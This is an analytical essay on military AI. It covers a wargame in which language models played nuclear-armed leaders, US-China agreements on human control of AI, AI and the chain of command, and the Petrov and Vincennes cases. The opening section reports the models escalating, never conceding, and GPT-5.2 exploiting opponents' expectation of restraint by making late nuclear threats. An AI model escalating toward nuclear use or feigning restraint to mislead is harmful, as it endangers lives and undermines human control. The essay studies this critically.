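| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column represent very few events. They are consistent with 14 appearances by each model, counting both sides of the games it played against itself, so 7% is one case and 14% is two. Both of GPT-5.2's cases resulted from random accidents that Payne had built in, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Each time, an accident turned the severe nuclear escalation GPT-5.2 had chosen into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once, by the fourth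 turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike, the situation closest to Schelling's.

The models never chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats provoked further escalation more often than they made an opponent back down.

GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it used them every time and won 75% of its games against those models. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint failed to anticipate the change. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the eleventh turn of twelve and assessed that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic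 nuclear threat and won. A decision aid that forecast a rival's behaviour from its record could make the same mistake and give a commander too low an estimate of *p*.

These deadlines made a loss final but did not give the models less time to think, so they are poor evidence that fast decisions cause first strikes. In Schelling's terms, a deadline lowers the value of peace for the losing side. If peace is worth −15 instead of 0, and striking first and being struck keep their original values of −20 and −100, the threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. Payne also notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

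The study has other limits as evidence about decision support. The models played leaders rather than advising them, and no human teams played the same games for comparison. The fictional states resembled Cold War superpowers, and one had risk-tolerant leaders. A model that threatens nuclear war in a game may give an officer different advice about a real ship.

These experiments also don't test whether leaders with AI advisers strike sooner than leaders without them. The closest evidence is the Carnegie Endowment's simulation of a Taiwan crisis, in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's reasoning.

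### The case that politics matters more

Caitlin Talmadge (2019) looked for Cold War cases in which new technology had caused escalation. She concluded that technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient, and that much depends on the political aims and military strategies leaders have already chosen. On this view, a government that wants to avoid war will use faster software for that purpose.

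The historical record also suggests that fear of an imminent attack rarely starts wars. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found only three cases among the interstate wars since 1816 in which one side attacked mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Striking first gave Israel a large advantage in 1967, when it destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. But in many other crises, one side could have gained by striking first and did not.

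Even a real missile may not provoke retaliation. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, a nuclear-armed rival. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan protested and demanded an inquiry, but did not retaliate.

Better information can also calm a rivalry, though it can reveal an enemy's weakness too. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed by 1961 that it had only a few, and the fear faded. AI that interprets images more accurately could similarly reassure a government that overestimates its rival. But the 1961 discovery also made a first strike look more feasible. During the Berlin crisis that year, White House staff studied how the United States might destroy the small Soviet force before it could be used.

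The sceptics are right that politics largely determines the value of peace and how likely an attack seems before any warning arrives. If a government puts the chance of attack at 0.1%, the false warning in the Schelling example would raise its estimate to only about 0.3%, far below either threshold. The same warning is dangerous if the estimate is already 5%. AI is therefore much more likely to turn an existing crisis into a war than to start a war between states on reasonable terms. Reiter's small count is only partly comforting, because one of his three wars killed millions of people.

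### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. They affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and for prudence in developing military AI, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (*On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary repeated the point.

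This promise is useful because a state may see an advantage in breaking it. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But the statement provides no way to verify that either country is keeping the promise. It also leaves both countries free to use AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, all of which could affect a leader's estimate of *p*.

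Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went further in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, as well as a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This work may matter more in a sudden military scare.

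The public texts do not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship's cargo would fit neither description unless troops had already acted on it. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents.

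In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asks who will sit at each end of the hotline. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the harder problem of how either government could assure the other that an AI-caused intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government planning an attack would also call to deny it, so a denial is useful evidence only if an attacker would find it harder to give than an innocent government would.

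In the Schelling example, the false warning raised the estimated chance of attack to 0.15. Suppose the accused government sends technical records showing how its software malfunctioned, and a real attacker would be half as likely as an innocent government to produce such convincing records. The estimate then falls to about 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1, and the frightened state waits. A bare denial would leave the estimate at 0.15, because an attacker would be just as likely to issue one. The channel would therefore be more useful if both governments decided in advance what evidence they could share without giving away secrets.

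Direct calls during a crisis also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for better communication about AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so it's unclear what counts as "major", or whether involvement requires more than an officer approving a machine's recommendation after 20 seconds. Liao told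 VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

None of this slows the race to adopt AI. Bessent said that the understanding would not affect competition between the United States and China, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

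## Does AI move decisions up or down the chain of command?

A rule that a human must take part in military decisions, like the one Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on in Shenzhen, does not specify which human. AI can move decisions down the chain of command by giving a lieutenant analysis that once required a staff, or up by giving a general a live view of what the lieutenant is doing. Officers who used earlier digital systems say these mostly helped senior officers take over small decisions, but Ukraine's army delegated widely while using a shared digital map in combat. No published data show that AI itself has moved decisions in either direction.

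### How mission command works

Suppose a brigade commander orders a battalion to keep the enemy from crossing a river until Thursday, so that another brigade can withdraw. The aim and the reason for it are the commander's intent. The battalion commander chooses the method, within limits such as a ban on shelling the town. He might destroy the bridges or defend the bank. If the enemy finds a ford that isn't on the map, he can move his reserves there without asking, because he knows what the order was for.

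Mission command also depends on reports in both directions. The battalion has to tell the brigade about the ford, and the brigade has to tell the battalion if the withdrawal finishes on Wednesday, because it would then have no reason to keep fighting for the river.

*From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a study for the Australian Army, traces delegated command to nineteenth-century Prussia, though most NATO armies adopted it only late in the Cold War. Prussian commanders delegated partly out of necessity, because their armies had grown too large to direct with the communications of the time. A general who can see and speak to every platoon can choose whether to delegate, and may decide differently for each subordinate depending on how much he trusts them.

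### Strategic corporals and tactical generals

In 1999 General Charles Krulak, the head of the US Marine Corps, wrote about the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose choices can have national effects. A corporal at a checkpoint may have to deal with an armed crowd in front of a television camera, with no time to ask for orders. Johnson argues that AI adds to this burden, because junior leaders will also have to judge whether a prediction is reliable, whether it is right to act on it, and whether someone should adjust the software. He doubts that training and recruitment can prepare them for this. Some may ignore the software or alter it without permission, and so work against their own government's aims.

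The "tactical general" is a senior officer who uses live data to make decisions normally left to junior officers. This can be reasonable, because the general knows his own intent better than anyone and can take personal responsibility for a risky strike. But he can attend to only a few places at once, and he may overestimate how much he sees of each.

Johnson expects AI to move more decisions both up and down the chain of command, and to weaken the link between generals and junior officers. If generals keep stepping in, junior officers get less practice at making decisions and have less reason to report what they see, so the generals lose the local knowledge that used to inform their plans. If an enemy then jams the network, junior officers have to make difficult decisions alone, with software they have rarely had to question.

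This is plausible if intervention is frequent, but Johnson gives no figures for how often it happens, and he calls how the two tendencies interact an open question. He also cites Perrow's work on accidents to argue that centralised command will make failures more likely. That work offers mixed support at best, since Johnson himself reports that Perrow doubted delegating decisions would make a complex, tightly coupled system safe.

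### Why the same software can do either

A senior officer's time normally limits how much he can centralise. In a hypothetical example, a headquarters supervises 12 platoons that each find four possible targets an hour, so it faces 48 decisions an hour. If the senior officer needs two minutes for each, he can make only 30 and must leave the other 18 to someone else. Software that prepares each case and cuts his time per decision to one minute lets him make all 48 without delegating, although he knows no more about the ground than before.

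The same software could instead go to the platoon leaders, who would then have fewer reasons to ask headquarters for help.

Some of the best data on this question come from factories. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), by Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano and colleagues, examines American and European manufacturers. Technology that helped people analyse information was associated with more autonomy for workers and plant managers, while technology that helped them communicate was associated with less. A platform like Maven does both, so we can't predict from this finding which effect will be stronger in a headquarters. It may depend on what each rank uses the platform for.

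### One truck and two headquarters

Suppose a drone films a pickup truck that will reach a village in six minutes. The software labels it a probable rocket carrier and recommends a strike. A lieutenant on a nearby hill can see that the tubes in the back look like irrigation pipes. The general's headquarters, 60 kilometres away, knows that an ally has asked for no strikes on that road today because its officials are using it. Two armies with identical software could handle the decision like this:

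| | Centralised headquarters | Decentralised headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| **What the general sees** | The live video, the label and the ally's request | The ally's request, and the video only if he opens it |
| **What the lieutenant sees** | The truck itself, and then an order | The truck itself, the video, the label and the recommendation |
| **Who decides** | The general | The lieutenant, within the rules of engagement |
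| **Who can refuse** | The lieutenant, by challenging a general who is watching the same truck | The lieutenant, by rejecting the recommendation, or the general, if he steps in within six minutes |
| **What the decider may not know** | The tubes look like pipes | The ally has asked for no strikes |

In both armies, someone other than the person deciding knows something that could stop the strike. One short message would be enough to pass it on, so the reporting between the two ranks may matter more than which of them decides.

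The software could make that message less likely. The lieutenant may assume that the general's screen shows more than he can see through his binoculars, and the general's staff may assume that the software already excludes the road.

A formal right to refuse is also less useful if using it is risky. Some of Neads and colleagues' interviewees feared that officers would hesitate to override a machine because they might later have to explain in court why their judgement was better. That fear could affect both junior and senior officers.

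### What Australian officers reported

Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 serving Australian officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. Many saw a conflict between the mission command in their manuals and the way their army operated. One said that "mission command and micromanagement tend to go hand-in-hand". Another complained that decision-making authority had gone to the people with "the least situational awareness". Others thought the army still practised mission command well.

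Digital maps of friendly units tended to reinforce the existing hierarchy because they gave higher headquarters a more detailed picture. Neads and colleagues call the result the "long-handled screwdriver", meaning that senior officers involve themselves in their subordinates' work. Some officers also blamed habit, saying that Australian officers were often most comfortable with small-unit tactics and so returned to them after promotion.

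Poor technology limited how far down the chain of command senior officers could intervene. Platoons and companies did not regularly appear on the digital map, and their radios carried very little data. One officer said some systems updated only every half hour, too slowly to coordinate with aircraft that crossed a unit's area in minutes. Once fighting began, commanders went back to voice radio. Better networks and AI could remove these limits and take away some of the freedom that junior officers had because of them.

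Neads and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. If AI makes junior commanders more capable, and seniors trust both them and the machines, seniors may delegate more. The threat of enemy attack could also encourage delegation, since radio signals reveal a unit's position, and an officer who would be killed within ten minutes of being found can't hold long daily conferences with superiors. Without that trust in junior commanders and machines, AI may lead seniors to interfere even more in their juniors' decisions. The British military has said it hopes for the first outcome.

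These interviews are the most direct evidence available, but they come from one army and predate the language models now in headquarters. The officers were describing digital maps and radios, and could only predict what AI would do. They may also remember the times a general interfered better than the many days when none did.

### Experience with drone video

Drone video is the closest precedent for the live picture that AI platforms offer. Senior officers in Iraq and Afghanistan were widely known for watching it obsessively, although Neads and colleagues think the politics of those wars also encouraged close control. In 2009, P. W. Singer wrote about tactical generals and described a four-star general who watched a compound for two hours, ordered the strike himself and chose the size of the bomb.

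The general's two hours may have made that strike more careful. But when several senior officers involve themselves this way, they create confusion. US forces that relied on distant headquarters for support reported "power struggles galore", with officers at the front receiving conflicting instructions. Such involvement doesn't require AI or even video. During the Vietnam War, senior American commanders circled above firefights in helicopters and gave orders to the company below.

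In February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province and killed as many as 23 civilians. A drone crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for hours, and analysts in Florida were also watching the video. The decision to strike was made at a low level, by an officer on the ground who relied on the crew's reports and did not learn what others had seen. The US military's investigation blamed the crew for inaccurate reporting, and command posts for failing to give him evidence that the vehicles were not a threat.

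### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine inherited a rigid Soviet command structure. *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (Bondar, 2025) reports that the country's leaders gave small units and junior officers wide authority because central orders could not keep up with Russian advances along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. Volunteers built applications, such as Kropyva and GIS Arta, that link observers and drones directly to artillery. The shared map, Delta, now has users from frontline soldiers to top commanders, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

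Ukraine's experience shows that an army can delegate widely and still give its generals a detailed picture. The software may not have caused the delegation, since the length of the front and the speed of the invasion had already made it necessary. Bondar doesn't measure how often senior officers now intervene, so delegation may have declined as Delta improved.

Russia's Svod system is an attempt to remedy slow central command with software. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, a Ukrainian report on a Forbes analysis, says it is meant to compensate for rigid top-down control and a shortage of experienced junior officers. The second purpose fits awkwardly with mission command, which assumes that subordinates are already competent. According to NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, a short paper from a NATO-linked research centre, Svod's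 automation mainly filters data and ranks targets. A new lieutenant who simply strikes the first target on the list therefore gains little real authority.

Formal authority in Russian systems stays with human commanders, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. An earlier Russian system had unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming, and it is unclear whether Svod, a later system with similar aims, is a new design or a reworked old one. CSIS would judge Russia's progress by faster decisions, closer links between sensors and weapons, and more resilient coordination. These are sensible measures of performance, but they would not show whether decisions had moved down the chain of command, because an army could improve on all three while its generals kept control of every strike.

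Another Russian programme could help superiors tighten their control. In 2025 the military began collecting drone video, strike results and performance figures for individual pilots, each linked to a personal identifier. CSIS describes uses for these records in analysis, training and AI development. They would also let a distant commander supervise each pilot far more closely.

Decisions may also move down for some tasks and stay at the top for others. RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* contrasts Russia's tactical flexibility with its operational rigidity. By that account, a drone crew might gain freedom to choose its next target while its superiors still have little freedom to change the campaign.

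### The proposal to filter information by rank

In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (US Army War College, 2025), Matei and Reed propose using AI to protect mission command, with detailed data flowing up from the field and short guidance flowing down. They cite research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

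Their method has two stages. In "condensation", software turns raw video and reports into organised records that show how people, places and events are connected. In "distillation", it selects what a particular commander needs, based on the few questions he has marked as critical. A battalion commander would receive one message that the main supply route is unusable, with a recommended alternative, instead of 40 separate reports about collapsed bridges.

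This would probably save time. Matei and Reed cite a simulation by West Point students in which AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. But that result doesn't show who made the decisions. The article's opening scene, in which a Ukrainian captain receives one useful alert and requests a strike, is fictional.

The proposal also gives higher headquarters the full picture of the battlefield that a tactical general needs. Matei and Reed acknowledge that this could tempt leaders to "hover over every tactical decision". They answer that the aim is to preserve initiative through careful integration, but a general can ignore that aim. An army that wanted a firmer safeguard could restrict who may open live video, or require senior officers to record a reason each time they take over a decision.

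Filtering may also remove information the junior officer needs. In the truck example, the ally's request would reach the lieutenant only if someone had thought to mark such requests as critical. If he receives a conclusion without the evidence behind it, he has little basis for refusing.

### Which data would settle the question?

Most of the evidence so far consists of interviews, doctrine and comparisons with older technology. Headquarters records would be much better. For each proposed strike, researchers would need to know:

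- the rank of the person who decided, and the lowest rank that the rules allowed to decide
- who had the live video open, and when
- the time of each step from detection to order
- who objected, and whether the objection changed the outcome
- whether a senior officer took over or reversed the decision.

Researchers could compare these records from before and after a unit received an AI tool, and with those of similar units that received it later. The Marine Corps, which opened Maven to every echelon in October 2026, would be a good place to start. Averages could be misleading, because juniors might gain hundreds of routine decisions while generals took over the few that mattered most. Rules also tighten when a war becomes politically sensitive, so the comparison would have to cover units under the same rules.

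Matei and Reed suggest time-stamping each step of a decision and tracking how often staff adopt the software's recommendations. A high adoption rate is hard to interpret on its own, since it could mean that the advice is good or that nobody checks it. Trainers could tell the difference by planting known errors in an exercise and recording which rank, if any, caught them.

Johnson's claim about the weakened link needs a different test. Instructors could cut the network without warning during exercises and compare how junior leaders perform. If Johnson is right, those whose seniors had often stepped in should do worse than the rest.

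Militaries may already hold much of the data on real strikes, because platforms like Maven let users order a strike and follow it on the same screen. They have good reason to keep this data secret, since an enemy who knew how long each approval took would know how quickly they had to move.

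## When does a commander's latitude contain an error, and when does it cause one?

At any rank, the freedom to overrule software is useful only if people overrule it at the right times. In 1983 a Soviet officer dismissed a false warning of nuclear attack. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser disregarded accurate data on their screens and shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. The officer and the crew each had only a few minutes to decide, and both relied partly on what they expected the enemy to do.

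Johnson expects commanders to need "intuition, latitude, and flexibility" to manage the surprises and disappointments that AI brings. He accepts that quick human judgements are often biased, but thinks they also work well under stress in new situations. He cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who overruled a machine, and a Patriot crew who failed to overrule theirs in 2003. He gives no example of someone who overruled a machine that was right, so his cases make latitude look safer than it is.

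### Petrov's false alarm

Johnson describes Petrov as a Soviet air force lieutenant who overrode "a nuclear launch directive" from an automated warning system. Petrov was in fact a lieutenant colonel in the Air Defence Forces, which were separate from the air force. The system gave him a warning, not an order to launch, and he had no power to launch anything. His job was to judge whether the warning was real and report to his superiors.

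On 26 September 1983, shortly after midnight, Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Petrov, he told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm. He later said he had been about 50% confident.

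Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He was an engineer who had helped write the system's instructions, and he knew that the Soviet Union had rushed it into service. He also told the BBC in 2013 that specialists watching the satellite data had seen no missiles, although protocol required him to rely on the computer. Ground radars had detected nothing either, but this was weak evidence at first because they couldn't see American missiles until late in their flight. As Johnson correctly says, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the false alarm.

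How close this came to war is uncertain. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have considered a nuclear launch on the evidence of a single system. Russia has an interest in reassuring people about its past controls, but even if the mission is right, Petrov saved Soviet leaders from having to weigh a false warning during a tense month.

Petrov's best-known argument, that nobody starts a war with five missiles, is also weaker than it sounds. Soviet leaders feared a surprise strike on the leadership, which might have needed only a few missiles. Before the Hamas attack of 2023, Israeli officers also dismissed evidence because they were sure of what the enemy would not do. Petrov's assumption was correct and theirs was not, but an officer on duty can't easily tell whether his own assumption is correct. Petrov's knowledge of the satellite system gave him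 a better reason to doubt the warning.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its captain, Will Rogers, had used his latitude to pursue them, and the pursuit took the ship into Iranian waters. Iran Air Flight 655 then took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot the airliner down with two missiles.

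According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing steadily along a commercial route and that its transponder was sending a civilian code. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the system did not label it as one. The crew had marked it as an assumed enemy, which was their usual practice for unidentified flights from Iran.

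A sailor then reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought his equipment had probably picked up another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left it set to the airport's range. Others in the control room then called out that the approaching aircraft was descending, although the recorded data showed it climbing. Fogarty's team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously make the evidence fit what they expect.

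Later analysts have offered an explanation that blames the system more. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a distant aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct data for that aircraft instead of the airliner. The consoles also showed altitude only as a number, so a sailor had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

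The crew had several chances to discover the mistake. One sailor checked a list of commercial flights but missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. An officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, had judged the aircraft no threat, but he did not intervene before Rogers fired. Some accounts say Carlson's crew assumed an Aegis cruiser must have better information than they did.

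Rogers let the aircraft come closer than the distance at which he had said he would fire, while his crew sent radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. He also told his superior that he intended to fire, and the superior agreed. But the superior was relying on the ship's own report of an F-14, so his approval added no new information.

Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the shootdown. Some historians think the shootdown helped persuade Iran's leaders that the United States was entering the war against them. That belief was mistaken, because Rogers had meant only to protect his ship.

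### How many errors latitude prevents

Suppose that a machine is wrong with probability *q*. A person who may overrule it rejects a share *h* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. Assume for simplicity that rejecting a wrong output leads to the right decision and rejecting a right one leads to a wrong decision. If everyone must follow the machine, the error rate is *q*. If people may overrule it, the error rate is

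*q*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *q*)*f*.

Latitude therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*f*.

Suppose a machine is wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000, and officers catch half of those errors. If they also reject 5% of its correct outputs, they let through 10 of the machine's errors and add 49 of their own, which raises the total from 20 to 59. They would do better than the machine alone only if they rejected fewer than about 1 in 98 of its correct outputs.

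The same inequality shows what officers need if their latitude is to help:

- **Authority to refuse.** If officers can't reject anything, *h* and *f* are both zero and every error of the machine gets through.
- **Time.** An officer who has no time to check will catch few errors, or will reject outputs on a hunch.
- **An independent source of information.** Without one, people may reject right and wrong outputs equally often. If *h* equals *f*, latitude helps only when the machine is wrong more than half the time.
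- **Knowledge of how the tool fails.** A machine that is wrong 2% of the time overall may be wrong half the time in certain conditions, such as low sunlight on high clouds. Officers who know this can save their doubts for those conditions.
- **No penalty for a justified delay.** Officers who expect punishment for waiting will accept a false alarm, or reject a reassuring reading, so that nobody can accuse them of doing nothing.

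The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful. If officers use their latitude only to pause and check, rejecting a correct output may do much less damage. Suppose each needless pause does a tenth as much harm as acting on one of the machine's errors. The 49 needless rejections then count as 4.9, and the total harm is 14.9 instead of 20, so officers who increased the harm by overruling the machine would reduce it by pausing.

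The most useful difference between Petrov and Rogers is that Petrov used his discretion to hold back a report of an attack, while Rogers used his to fire. An armed force could give junior officers wide freedom to delay a strike and much less freedom to launch one when the machine's data count against launching.

But delay is not always safe. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark. The ship did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. If the warning at Serpukhov-15 had been real, Petrov's government would have had fewer than 30 minutes, and he would have used up several of them.

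### The two cases against the five conditions

| Condition | Petrov, 1983 | Rogers, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority to refuse** | Partly met. He could call the alarm false, but his superiors could have disagreed. | Met. He could hold fire or shoot, and his superior left the decision to him. |
| **Time** | Barely met. He had a few minutes and one main problem. | Not met. He had less than four minutes, during a gun battle. |
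| **Independent source** | Partly met. Specialists saw no missiles, but the radars could not yet confirm it. | Available but unused. The Sides and the flight list both held useful evidence. |
| **Knowledge of how the tool fails** | Met. He knew the system was new and unreliable. | Not met. The crew did not notice the misdirected equipment or any mix-up of track numbers. |
| **No penalty for a justified delay** | Not met. His superiors later reprimanded him over an incomplete log. | Not met. The Navy had punished the captain of the Stark for failing to defend his ship. |

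Authority isn't enough to contain an error, because Rogers had more of it than Petrov. Time doesn't distinguish the cases well either. Petrov decided about five minutes after the alarm, and Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. But Petrov could give the problem his full attention, while Rogers was directing a turning ship in a surface battle as his crew shouted conflicting reports.

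The Vincennes case also suggests that the condition about independent information needs tightening. The F-14 code came from separate equipment and seemed to be independent evidence that the aircraft was not civilian. The evidence was independent, but it concerned a different aircraft. A second source helps only if the people using it can confirm that both sources refer to the same object.

The last condition was not met in either case, so it can't explain the different outcomes, and Petrov evidently did not need it. It probably matters more for the average officer. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, and he thought any of them would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the Soviet Union avoided a dangerous report because he was the one on duty that night.

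Two famous incidents can't establish how often latitude helps. Writers remember Petrov because he was right and the Vincennes because so many people died, but nobody counts the occasions when an officer overruled a machine and little happened. Trainers could estimate both *h* and *f* by giving crews both false readings and correct ones that look implausible. An exercise with only false readings would reward officers who distrust everything.

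After 1988 the US Navy funded research on decisions under stress, known as TADMUS. One of its experimental displays set out the evidence for and against an aircraft being hostile. Such a display would have addressed the problem on the Vincennes more directly than a general instruction to trust Aegis, since the crew never compared all the evidence with their belief that the aircraft was an F-14.

### Perrow's dilemma of control

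Even an officer who meets all five conditions may be unable to contain an error if the rest of the system moves too fast. This follows from Charles Perrow's argument that complex systems need local discretion, while tightly coupled ones need central control because one person's improvisation can do damage elsewhere before anyone can correct it. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully provide both, and he concluded that some systems that need both, including nuclear weapons, should be abandoned.

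Johnson relies both on Perrow, who doubted that delegation would make such systems safe, and on Boyd, who advised senior commanders to stay out of tactical decisions and let tactical commanders take the initiative. He doesn't reconcile the two, so his call for more latitude doesn't explain how a junior officer would know the consequences of an unexpected decision.

The Vincennes case had some of the faults of both arrangements. Rogers had wide discretion, but the useful local knowledge was on another ship, the Sides, whose commander had no authority over him. His superior could have stopped him, but knew only what the Vincennes had reported. Giving his superior the final decision would have changed little unless that officer had also heard from the Sides.

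Other researchers think organisations can escape the dilemma. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) found that crews on American aircraft carriers followed the normal hierarchy for routine work but deferred to whoever had the relevant skill when flight operations became intense. Karl Weick (1987) argued that a shared culture can give people the same assumptions and so make it safe to let them decide for themselves. Mission command works on a similar principle, since everyone knows the senior commander's aim.

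This is a good answer for crews who practise the same task together every day, but it may not transfer to a headquarters whose software keeps changing. A deck crew can learn over months how an aircraft behaves when something is wrong, but the Pentagon wants to be able to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their release. Officers who understand the general's aim in the same way can still have very different ideas of when the new model is unreliable.

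### Slower, looser or separate

The other way out of the dilemma is to change the system so that people no longer face both demands at once. The simplest change is to slow it down at irreversible steps. A headquarters could prepare a strike at full speed, then require a fixed pause before release unless the target was about to attack. The officials who halted the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to reread the report because no troops had yet gone aboard. At Minab a pause alone might have achieved little, because reviewers would have seen no reason to object in the old record.

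Some tasks leave commanders no time to slow down and investigate a doubtful warning. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 about a planned space-based interceptor that might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Commanders would have to use their judgement beforehand, by deciding when the system may fire and what it must never attack.

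Enemy pressure can also leave too little time to review targets. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, argues that when there are more targets than any operator can review, a rule requiring human authorisation can survive in name only. It reports that many frontline units have only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength. Those units can't easily assign more people to check targets, and they may lose more people if they slow down.

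Loosening the coupling means putting a buffer between steps, so that a mistake in one doesn't automatically trigger the next. Petrov was such a buffer, because the satellite data had to pass through him before it reached the leadership as a confirmed attack. Forces that can survive a first strike are another buffer, since they reduce the need to act on an uncertain warning.

Automation can sometimes create this kind of buffer. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders could wait for better evidence without losing the ability to respond. His argument is plausible for a leader who trusts the system, but Perimeter was also new, secret and complicated, and it could fail in its own ways.

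The third option is to keep the sources of information separate. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because training data had entered the live warning system. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more missiles would have failed here, since the attack on the screens was as large as a real one might be. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. By then, some fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off.

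Extra warning sources can also produce false alarms. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a radar in New Jersey that the United States had turned towards Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. On 28 October a test tape simulated an attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon, and the radar's operators reported a missile heading for Florida. The radar was meant to improve warning, but for a few minutes it made the crisis more dangerous. Perrow's worry about added safeguards therefore applies to separate sources too, though the 1979 case shows why armed forces still need such sources.

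### What the present rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). US officials have explained that "appropriate" may differ between weapons and situations, and that it doesn't always require a person to control the weapon by hand.

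Some flexibility makes sense, because a missile defence system with 90 seconds to act can't have the same kind of human involvement as a strike that a staff has planned for a week. But a commander can meet the standard on paper without the time or evidence to judge anything. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a target has exercised some judgement, and the standard's wording alone doesn't settle whether it was enough.

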